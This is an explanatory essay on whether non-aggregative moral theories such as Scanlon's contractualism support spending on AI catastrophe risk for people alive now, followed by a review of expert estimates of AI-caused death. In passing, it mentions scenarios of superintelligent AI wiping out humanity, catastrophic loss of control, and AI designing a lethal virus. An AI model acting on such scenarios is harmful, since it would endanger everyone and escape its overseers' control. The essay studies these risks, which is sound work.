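# AI Catastrophe Risk and the Individual Complaints of People Alive Today

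## Individual complaints and the refusal to add them up

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people misusing them, kill much or all of humanity. People who want more money spent on preventing one often argue from totals. They multiply the number of lives at stake by how much a project lowers the probability of losing them, and many also count the people who would otherwise be born over the coming centuries. By this calculation, a tiny reduction in a small probability can be worth more than medicine for people who are sure to die without it.

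Some moral philosophers reject aggregation, which means adding up what different people stand to gain or lose, so that many small stakes can outweigh one large one. They consider instead what each person could say on her own behalf. A person has a complaint against an option if it leaves her worse off than another option would. Some writers call a complaint a claim, which is the same thing seen as a call for help. The complaints at issue here are those of people already born. Philosophers dispute whether someone who never comes to exist can have a complaint, but a living person whom an AI system might kill plainly has something to lose. How strong her complaint is, and how it compares with that of someone in extreme poverty who needs help now, depends on the method used to compare complaints.

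### Scanlon's contractualism

The best-known theory of this kind is contractualism, which the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon sketched in 1982 and developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its central formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry gives in full, is roughly that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. In other words, an act is wrong when, for every principle that would permit it, somebody has good enough reason to reject that principle.

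Scanlon's test is what a person could reasonably refuse, meaning what she could refuse with good reason, whether or not she does refuse. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains the word "reasonably" by contrast with a cruder theory, on which an act is right if the people it affects actually accept the reasons for it. Some people think so little of their own interests that they put up with bad treatment, which the cruder theory would count as right.

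Scanlon's 1998 theory tests principles rather than single acts because people have to live with whatever a principle allows everyone to do repeatedly. Suppose a practice mildly amuses those who engage in it and does its victims trivial harm each time. People who encounter it every day may end up seriously harmed, and they can object on that ground because all the small harms fall within one life. But a person's reason for rejecting a principle has to come from her own life, so the fact that a thousand other people would suffer alongside her gives her no further reason. Philosophers call this the individualist restriction. Nor can she object simply that the act would wrong her, because the theory is supposed to explain wrongness.

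To choose between principles, we find the person each one would burden most and compare these people's complaints one against one. We then adopt the principle whose most burdened person has the weakest complaint. This is called pairwise comparison, and full non-aggregation is the view that only pairwise comparisons determine what we should do.

Scanlon illustrates this with a case called Transmitter Room. Millions of people are watching the World Cup final when equipment at the television station falls on Jones, a technician, and starts giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to help him is to cut the transmission for fifteen minutes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of spending charitable money, runs the case through several rival principles. Jones would be left where he is under both "do whatever would make things go best" and "do whatever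 would help the most people", and he can object to both that his agony would continue. A third principle is to prevent serious harm to a few even if this causes minor inconvenience to many. A viewer can object to it only because she would miss fifteen minutes of football. Nobody can reasonably reject that principle, so the station has to stop the broadcast.

As an invented example, if Jones's pain has a strength of 1,000 and each of 100 million viewers would suffer a loss of strength 0.01, the viewers' losses sum to one million. That is a thousand times Jones's pain, so anyone who adds up the losses will keep the match on the air. A pairwise comparison weighs Jones's 1,000 against a single viewer's 0.01, and it would be the same with 100 billion viewers.

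### Why not add?

Most people agree that the station should help Jones. Their agreement is some evidence against adding up complaints, but it doesn't show what is wrong with doing so. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the two usual explanations. One is what John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called the separateness of persons. Each viewer misses fifteen minutes, and nobody experiences the combined loss of three thousand years, so nobody has one enormous complaint against helping Jones.

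The other explanation, which Curran takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, concerns respect. A bystander might be able to stop a driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man, but only by making every passenger very late. If she starts counting passengers to see whether there are enough to justify letting the train run on, she has already failed to take seriously what the man stands to lose. Some philosophers say that respect forbids her to consider the passengers' lateness at all, while others say only that the lateness must not be among her reasons for letting him die.

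Someone can accept all this and still grant that, with enough passengers, the delay would be a worse outcome than the man's death. Curran distinguishes the claim that no number of small harms is ever as bad as a death from the claim that it would be wrong to let the man die even if his death were the lesser evil. She argues from the second claim, which is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on how bad the delays are in total.

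The two explanations have different implications when the stakes are equal. Nobody dies five deaths, just as nobody misses three thousand years of football. If the lack of a single sufferer were enough to forbid adding harms up, five deaths would weigh no more than one, which most people find hard to believe. The appeal to respect doesn't have this implication, because counting other people's deaths against the death a man faces does not insult him.

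### When numbers count

The standard test is a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia entry draws from a 1977 article by John Taurek. The tide has cut off six swimmers, five on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same complaint against being left to drown, so pairwise comparison ends in a tie. One response is to toss a coin, because that gives everyone an even chance of rescue and any other procedure gives someone a lower one.

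In 1998 Scanlon offered the tie-breaking argument to show that the lifeguard must save the five. If there were one person on each rock, their claims would balance. Suppose a second person joins the first. If the lifeguard still tosses a coin or goes to the lone swimmer, she acts just as she would if the second person were not there, and that person can object to being treated as absent. Scanlon concluded that numbers decide between equal complaints without anyone adding the complaints up. Michael Otsuka replied in 2000 that the argument does not show this, because neither of the two swimmers, taken alone, has a stronger claim than the lone swimmer, and making no difference to the lifeguard's choice is not a further loss to either of them.

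Cases with unequal stakes are harder. Curran's example is a choice between saving one person from death and saving ten others from quadriplegia, paralysis of all four limbs. A full non-aggregationist would save the dying person, whose complaint is the strongest, even if ten thousand others would be paralysed. Many who would help Jones without hesitation cannot accept this. They turn to limited aggregation, the view that complaints may be added up, but only those strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing complaint. The relevance threshold is the minimum strength, relative to that strongest complaint, that a complaint needs to count. Philosophers disagree about how to tell which complaints meet it, and the answer decides cases. Suppose the complaint against death has a strength of 100 and each complaint against quadriplegia has a strength of 60. If the threshold is 50, the ten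 complaints sum to 600 and the ten people should be saved. If it is 70, none of the ten complaints counts and the dying person should be saved.

| Choice | Adding everything | Full non-aggregation | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's agony, or an interrupted match for millions | Keep the match on | Help Jones | Help Jones |
| One life, or five lives | Save the five | A tie, which numbers may break | Save the five |
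| One life, or ten people's quadriplegia | Prevent the quadriplegia | Save the life | Prevent the quadriplegia, if it is relevant to a death |

Rethink Priorities argues that anyone who accepts the tie-breaking argument should end up with limited aggregation. If a rescuer must choose between Nora, who will otherwise die, and one person who will otherwise become paraplegic, Nora comes first. If a second person facing paraplegia is added, saving Nora outright would treat that person as absent, so the rescuer owes some response, perhaps a lottery weighted heavily in Nora's favour. Rethink Priorities thinks that as more people are added, saving the many eventually becomes the only acceptable choice. That last step needs a further assumption, because Nora's chance could fall by a smaller amount with each person added and never drop below, say, three in four. Still, a contractualist who lets numbers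 break ties has some trouble explaining why they should count for nothing as soon as the stakes differ slightly.

Derek Parfit, a long-standing critic of the individualist restriction, made the same point with an example about years of life. Without treatment, Blue and a million other people will all die at thirty. One treatment would let Blue alone live to seventy, and another would let everyone, including Blue, live to thirty-five. Blue would lose thirty-five years if the second were chosen, and each of the others would lose five if the first were chosen. Pairwise comparison therefore favours the first treatment, even though the second would give the others five million more years of life in total. Parfit thought this conclusion clearly false.

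### What Scanlon now withdraws

Scanlon begins *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper for a New York University law school colloquium in October 2025, by saying that his two particular contributions to this approach "may well have been mistakes". One was to build a specific moral theory on the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to others. The other was to call the theory contractualism. The name suggests that morality rests on some actual or imagined agreement, but he thinks it rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. He still thinks that justifiability to others is the right place to start. He sees serious problems in his formulation but does not regret offering it, and he somewhat regrets the name.

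In 1998, Scanlon treated reasonable rejection as what he now calls strictly bilateral, meaning that he compared one person's reason for rejecting a principle only with the single strongest reason on the other side and left everyone else out. He now thinks this conflicts with contractualism itself, which requires principles to be justifiable in light of everybody's reasons. In his view, a principle that lets the lifeguard save the smaller group fails that requirement. He accepts Otsuka's objection to the tie-breaking argument and says it was a mistake to deal with Transmitter Room by barring interpersonal aggregation altogether.

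He keeps the rule that only an individual's own personal reasons can ground the rejection of a principle, but he lets numbers count among the reasons not to reject it. Reasons add up within one person's deliberation. For example, a father whose wife wants help has more reason to leave work early if his daughter also wants him to hear her practise. The lone swimmer, deciding whether he can reject a principle of saving the larger group, must likewise consider the reasons of everyone on the other rock, which are all reasons for him not to reject it. One of them counterbalances his own reason and nothing counterbalances the rest, so he cannot reasonably reject the principle.

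Whether it is wrong to save the smaller group is a harder question. Suppose four people are on one rock and three on another, and one of the four wants to reject a principle that permits saving the three. She cannot cite her companions' deaths as her own reason. But if she rejects the principle, her companions will live too, which weakens the case against her rejecting it. Their three reasons balance those of the three people on the other rock, so her own reason is unopposed. Reasons against rejecting a principle thus add up, but reasons for rejecting it do not, which Scanlon admits may seem surprising.

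If numbers count in this way, something else has to keep the football viewers from outweighing Jones. Scanlon appeals to relevance, which he thinks depends on the decision and the relation between the people involved as well as the size of the loss. Viewers who were promised an uninterrupted match, or paid for one, have a reason that the station must respect when it schedules routine maintenance. But Jones's agony cancels that obligation, so the viewers have no claims left to add up. Scanlon has no general account of relevance, and he concedes that treating it as a moral question weakens his theory's power to explain morality in more basic terms. His argument about numbers also covers only equal stakes. He says that extending it to deaths against paraplegia would require settling how many cases of paraplegia can counterbalance a death, and he knows of no satisfactory general way to do that.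 Even so, his position is closer to limited aggregation than to the full non-aggregation that his 1998 book made famous.

### Complaints about risks

In all these cases the rescuer knows what will happen. Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe will happen, so a living person's complaint about it is a complaint about a risk, and there are two ways to measure such a complaint. Curran explains them with a case adapted from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five available doses of a medicine. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease and die unless each of the five gets a dose as a vaccine. Nobody knows which one it will be.

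On the ex ante view, we judge each person's complaint by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so we discount a harm by its probability for her. Bernard faces near-certain death and the others each face a one-in-five risk of death, so Bernard gets the medicine.

On the ex post view, we assess the complaint of whoever ends up suffering the harm and discount it by the chance that someone will suffer it. One of the five is sure to die without the vaccine, so that person's complaint, whoever it is, is not discounted and is as strong as Bernard's.

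The two measures still differ when the harm is uncertain. If there were a 60 per cent chance that one of the five would fall ill, and each were equally at risk, the ex post complaint would be worth 0.6 of a death, while each person's ex ante complaint would be worth 0.12. Suikkanen reports in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that critics fault the ex ante view for giving moral weight to irrelevant facts about people's identities, and the ex post view for its verdicts on policies that spread risks across a whole society.

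## The argument from each living person's chance of being killed by AI

Anyone who refuses to add up complaints cannot defend work on AI safety by multiplying a small risk by eight billion lives. She may not need to. If the risk is large, each living person has something to say on her own behalf, and the case for reducing the risk can start from her alone:

1. Each person now alive has a substantial probability of dying in an AI catastrophe before she would have died of something else.
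2. A substantial probability of death gives a person a serious complaint on her own behalf.
3. A serious complaint keeps its strength when nobody adds other people's complaints to it.
4. Therefore, views that reject aggregation must give serious weight to AI safety, even if future people have no complaints at all.

A person's exposure, written q, is her probability of being killed by AI. It is smaller than the probability of a catastrophe, because some people would survive and others would die of something else first. If a catastrophe that kills half of humanity has a 4 per cent chance of happening in her lifetime, and she is as likely as anyone else to be killed, q is 2 per cent. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes two ways the economist Charles Jones thinks everyone could die. Someone could use AI to engineer a supervirus, or a superintelligent AI could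 wipe people out, perhaps without malice.

Most people take even a modest chance of death seriously. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. That implies she would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, more than US annual output per person. If complaints can't be aggregated, she can't appeal to other people's deaths, but her own complaint doesn't depend on them. Someone with a one-in-twenty chance of dying in an AI catastrophe has as much at stake as someone with the same chance of dying of a disease.

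### The case for living people in economics

Jones argues directly from the deaths of people already alive, though as an economist and not as a contractualist. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans cut back their economic activity by nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He admits there is little sense that 4 per cent was the right amount. To find a better answer for AI, he models a representative person who divides her income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, and who cares only about her own life. If s is the share of income she should spend on the risk, then

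s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is what her remaining years are worth to her, in multiples of a year's consumption. At $10 million, it is about 180 times the average American's 2023 consumption of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, both of which Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. She should therefore spend about 1.8 per cent of her income on reducing the risk.

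In this model, the same person pays and benefits, so Jones does not have to weigh one person's small gain against another's large loss. If everyone were like this person, a non-aggregationist could accept the policy, because each would rather have the lower risk than the money. But the model includes nobody dying of malaria, so it does not settle who should come first when the same money could save someone else.

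Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also leave future generations out of their main argument. They think governments should not be guided by longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the far future. The best-known argument for longtermism implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so they think a democratic government cannot use it. They rely instead on standard cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what different people would pay for protection, so someone who rejects aggregation cannot simply adopt their conclusion.

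### Curran's ten patients

Two arguments from inside the non-aggregative tradition support the opposite conclusion. In a case Curran calls Catastrophic Risk, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay for either a treatment for ten patients or AI security research. The patients have tried everything else, will certainly die without the treatment and will almost certainly live with it. The research would protect a country of 100 million people who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes. It would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, against about ten for the treatment. Curran uses the case as a stand-in for choices that affect people in the far future, but its 100 million people are alive, so her verdict applies to the living too.

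On the ex ante view, each patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as any citizen's, so a full non-aggregationist who gives to either cause must choose the patients. Limited aggregation also favors the patients unless a tiny risk of death is relevant to near-certain death. Curran thinks it is not, because it would be wrong to let someone die to spare oneself so small a risk. She argues that the ex post view favors the patients too, because the citizens would all die together or not at all.

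Curran measures a complaint by the difference an option makes to a person's expected well-being, so each citizen's complaint is about a change in risk of five in ten million. But at one point she describes the citizens as complaining of a one-in-a-million risk, which is their whole exposure. The patients have the stronger complaints on either figure, though the mistake could change the answer in a case with a larger risk and a weaker remedy.

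Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* gives two more cases with the same structure. In Chancy Treatment, a cheap pill would remove a 0.005 per cent risk of fatal disease from each of 100 million people, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure one man who already has the disease. In Natural Disaster, an engineering project would protect a city of 10 million people from a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing them all, and the same resources could save one patient. The pill and the project would each save 5,000 lives in expectation. Ex ante contractualism favours the single patient in both cases.

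Few people will find that easy to accept. Curran notes that the pill looks much like ordinary public health policy, and that governments seem obliged to protect cities from volcanoes even if some patients go without treatment. In the 2022 paper she does not claim that the ban on aggregation must take priority. She still thinks a plausible theory should forbid letting one man die to spare a trainload of passengers a delay, and should at least permit work on catastrophic risk, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

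### Rethink Priorities on malaria nets

Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author made a similar case in *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023), written for Rethink Priorities. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. They argue in three steps that contractualism favours helping the world's poorest people over reducing the risk of human extinction.

They begin with harms that are certain to occur unless someone intervenes. Preventing a few grave harms of this kind takes priority over preventing a far larger number of comparatively tiny ones, as in Scanlon's Transmitter Room. If anything, they think that example understates the point, because the station causes the viewers' loss, and causing a small harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent one.

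They then extend the conclusion to risks by adopting the ex ante view. Scanlon held an ex post view, but they think the ex ante view deals better with vaccines that improve everyone's prospects beforehand but end up harming a few people. In their example, Amy has a 0.5 probability of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 0.01 probability, and we can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Removing the 200 smaller risks would save two lives in expectation, and removing Amy's would save half a life in expectation, but they conclude that her claim probably outweighs the others. They think a 0.01 risk compares to her 0.5 risk roughly as missing a few minutes of football compares to the technician's electric shocks.

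The comparison with football is doubtful. By the official American figure, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the person who faces it, and nobody would pay that to see the rest of a match. Amy still wins a strict pairwise comparison, since her 0.5 risk of death is greater than 0.01. On limited aggregation, however, the result depends on whether a 0.01 risk is serious enough to count beside hers. The paper accepts that contractualists may save 1,000 people who each have a 0.49 risk before one person with a 0.5 risk, but it does not say where between 0.49 and 0.01 the smaller risks stop counting.

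The last step applies the argument to the actual choice of charity. Donating to AMF is more like giving nets to people picked at random from a large region than to people who would certainly die without them, so the donor lowers each person's risk by a fairly small amount. Rethink Priorities argues that a donor who tries to prevent extinction lowers each living person's risk by far less. The online summary of the argument calls anyone's claim to help against extinction "Not strong at all", but its reason, that any particular future person is very unlikely ever to exist, does not apply to people alive today.

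The co-authors consider the objection that AI is a much larger threat than an asteroid and that we may be able to do much more about it. They call the objection fair and say that work on AI risk "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if the probability of extinction is high enough and a donor can make a large enough difference. They add that the catastrophe must also come soon enough to affect people alive now, that a donor who lowers the risk only slightly gives each person only a slight benefit, and that many estimates of the risk in the next few decades are low. They doubt that most people, given their own estimates, should rank AI work first.

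### Exposure and risk reduction

The numbered argument at the start of this section is about exposure, but a donor, government or company is answerable only for the part of that exposure it can change. A man who is sure to die of an incurable disease has no complaint against a hospital that cannot help him. Similarly, a high chance of dying in an AI catastrophe gives a person no complaint against a donor whose money would not change that chance.

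The amount by which an action lowers someone's exposure is its risk reduction, written Δq. If f is the share of the risk that the action removes, then

Δq = q × f.

On the ex ante view, the strength of a living person's complaint depends on Δq. The critics' cases all combine a small q with a large f.

| Case | Each person's exposure in the larger group (q) | Share removed (f) | Risk reduction (Δq) | Competing complaint |
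|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | Half | 1 in 2,000,000 | Near-certain death |
| Amy and the 200 | 1 in 100 | All | 1 in 100 | A 1 in 2 chance of death |
| Chancy Treatment | 1 in 20,000 | All | 1 in 20,000 | Near-certain death |
| Natural Disaster | 1 in 2,000 | All | 1 in 2,000 | Near-certain death |

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will say that one in a million is far too low a value for q. If q were 5 per cent and Arthur's donation still halved it, each citizen's chance of death would fall by 2.5 percentage points, and each citizen's complaint would be 50,000 times as strong as in Curran's case. But it is hard to believe that one philanthropist could halve a 5 per cent risk. If his money removed one part in 100,000 of that risk, Δq would be five in ten million, the same as in Curran's case. Curran makes a related point about the far future, where she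 says catastrophe may be very likely and there is still not much we can do about it.

Each person's chance of being killed by AI, q, still matters, because the reduction in their risk is q multiplied by the share of the risk an action removes. A programme that removes a hundredth of the risk lowers each person's chance of being killed by one in 10,000 if q is 1 per cent, and by one in 1,000 if q is 10 per cent. Two people who agree about how effective the programme is can therefore disagree tenfold about how strong a complaint it answers.

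A relative reduction in risk is also easy to confuse with an absolute one. Rethink Priorities supposes that efforts against extinction might reduce the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000, and then speaks of "multiplying through". If the reduction is absolute, everyone's chance of death falls by 1 in 10,000, whatever it was before. If it is relative and q is 5 per cent, the chance falls by only 1 in 200,000, a twentieth as much. Neither figure means much until we know whose efforts are in question and what they cost.

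A version of the argument that avoids the gap would start from the claim that a particular donor, government or company can substantially lower each living person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. It would add that if this agent does not do so, each of those people has a serious complaint against it. Whether these claims are true depends on the agent.

### A donor, a government and a company

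Suppose, as an invented example, that $1 billion of safety research would lower everyone's exposure from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent, and that every dollar contributes equally. A donor who gives $5,000 then lowers each person's exposure by five in a billion. Across eight billion people that is 40 lives in expectation, so anyone who adds up the benefits would prefer her gift to a $5,000 operation that saves one patient. On a pairwise comparison, the patient's complaint is 200 million times as strong as that of any person the research would protect. A q of 5 per cent is a serious danger, but her gift barely reduces it for any one person.

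She might reply that we should judge a principle for donors in general, since Scanlon tests principles rather than single acts. If 200,000 people each gave $5,000, they would fund the whole programme and lower everyone's exposure by one in 1,000. But the same money could pay for 200,000 operations, each for a patient who would otherwise certainly die. With the gifts pooled, each patient's complaint is still 1,000 times as strong as that of a person exposed to the AI risk, down from 200 million times.

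A government can spend enough to change the risk noticeably. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. The best policy would be to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent and reduce each person's chance of death by about one in 300.

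Jones assumed these figures for effectiveness rather than measuring them. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, or if the money were a fifth as effective, the right amount to spend in his model would be nothing. He also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent and the effectiveness of spending varied widely. The right amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

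On a pairwise comparison, a patient facing certain death has a stronger complaint than someone denied even a one-in-300 reduction in the risk of being killed by AI. If the government took the money from hospitals, the comparison would go against the spending, as it does with the volcano and Donald. If it instead raised taxes on people who can afford them, the competing complaint would be about lost income, and Jones's calculation gives some reason to think that people on American incomes would accept that loss in return for the lower risk. The strength of the case for government spending therefore depends on who bears the loss as well as on Δq.

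A company that builds dangerous AI has more control over the danger, because it can stop. Suppose one company's project raises everyone's chance of being killed by AI from 4 per cent to 5 per cent. Cancelling it would lower each person's chance of death by one in 100, which is 2 million times the reduction the donor could buy with $5,000. The company would also be causing the risk. Rethink Priorities remarks that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent one, and this seems to apply to risks as well. Unless the project itself would save lives, nobody would face certain death if it were cancelled. The first people to lose would be the company's owners, staff and customers.

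The company may answer that a rival would build much the same system anyway. If the rival's version would create nine-tenths of the extra risk, cancelling the project would lower each person's risk by only one in 1,000. The complaint against the company is then ten times weaker if it is measured by what this company alone can change, and the rival could say the same in its own defence. Someone who tests principles can reply that a principle letting each company go ahead because the other would do so leaves everyone with the whole extra risk of one in 100, and that each person can reject it on that ground.

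## How large the risk is for a person alive now

The strength of every complaint in the last section depended on q, the probability that AI kills a given person, and the worked examples assumed a value for it. There are no past cases to count, so the evidence for q consists of judgments by AI researchers, practised forecasters and people inside the AI companies. Nearly all of them were asked about humanity as a whole, and some of the questions also covered outcomes other than death. Their figures need to be adjusted before they can be used to estimate the chance that AI kills a particular forty-year-old.

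### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its general question about the worst outcomes, which sets no deadline, it asks what probability they put on future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people survive but permanently lose control over their collective future.

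AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more.

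The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the general question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives their median as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from 0 to 70 per cent. The median therefore doubled to 10 per cent in a little over a year, while the mean rose by only two points. The doubling probably overstates how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small group of respondents moves. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a median of only 2 per cent, but it asked whether high-level machine intelligence would turn out "extremely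 bad (e.g., human extinction)", so its median is not directly comparable with the other two.

The 2024 answers were published more than 18 months after they were collected. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it drew on. A bigger problem for anyone who wants to know her chance of dying is that the question counts extinction and disempowerment together. People who cite the result often overlook this distinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, describes the researchers' median view as roughly a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". If the typical researcher put half of that probability on outcomes that people survive, the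 figure for extinction would be 5 per cent, but the answers can't be used to check that split.

Some critics object to asking the question at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that the framing of the 2023 round promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. Another study, described by Portfolio, gives this some support, since only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can believe in a one-in-ten danger and still worry more about disinformation. Researchers may also answer "10 per cent" when asked, without having thought about it for long.

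Cybernews ran a newer, much smaller poll of 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more. In the AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. Because the Cybernews poll had so few respondents and a vaguer outcome, it can't show whether opinion has shifted since 2024.

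### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In that round, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The outcome includes extinction but not disempowerment, and the question has explicit deadlines.

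The institute asked for these forecasts under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the medians were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. A single combined figure depends on how likely each scenario is. Equal weights would give about 3 per cent by 2050, though medians do not average exactly. Actual progress may also fall between the two scenarios.

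In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action first.

Superforecasters also expect serious harm from AI but may doubt that it will grow into mass death. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for the median expert and 35 per cent for the public. Yet in a tournament the same institute reported in 2023, superforecasters' estimates of existential risk were about a tenth of domain experts', according to Kauk.

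### Statements by people who build AI

The highest estimates come from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, known as alignment, supported him. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent.

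Hubinger's 10 per cent is much more pessimistic than the AI Impacts survey's median of 10 per cent, because it covers only extinction and only ten years. His deadline also moved earlier as others repeated the remark. The newspaper's summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which attacks the figure, restated it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Ten per cent over the four years to 2030 is two and a half times as much risk per year as 10 per cent over ten years.

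Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50 per cent with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic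 and irreversible loss of control very soon. Some or all of us might survive such a loss of control.

These people know the systems well, but they were not chosen as a representative sample of their profession. Irving and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both appear in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that figure absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

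Other experts reject the forecasts or the practice of making them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one of the pessimists' most common scenarios, in which an AI designs a lethal virus. He thinks such a design would probably fail because it has to work in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment. His objection is more specific than Khlaaf's but addresses only that scenario.

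| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 1% | – |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 5% | – |
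| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% (his own estimate) | – |

### When the danger would come

Most AI extinction scenarios involve systems far more capable than today's, so a forecast of catastrophe usually depends on a forecast of when those systems will arrive. At the fast end, Coxon and Williams talk about the next three or four years. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, told the interviewer Wiblin in July 2026 that he could not rule out nine months, a figure he associated with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

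Ord's own median forecast for transformative AI is 2038. He uses the term for systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. He expects delay partly because he thinks a brilliant system fresh from training would be like a brilliant new graduate, who might need six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to match people with long experience.

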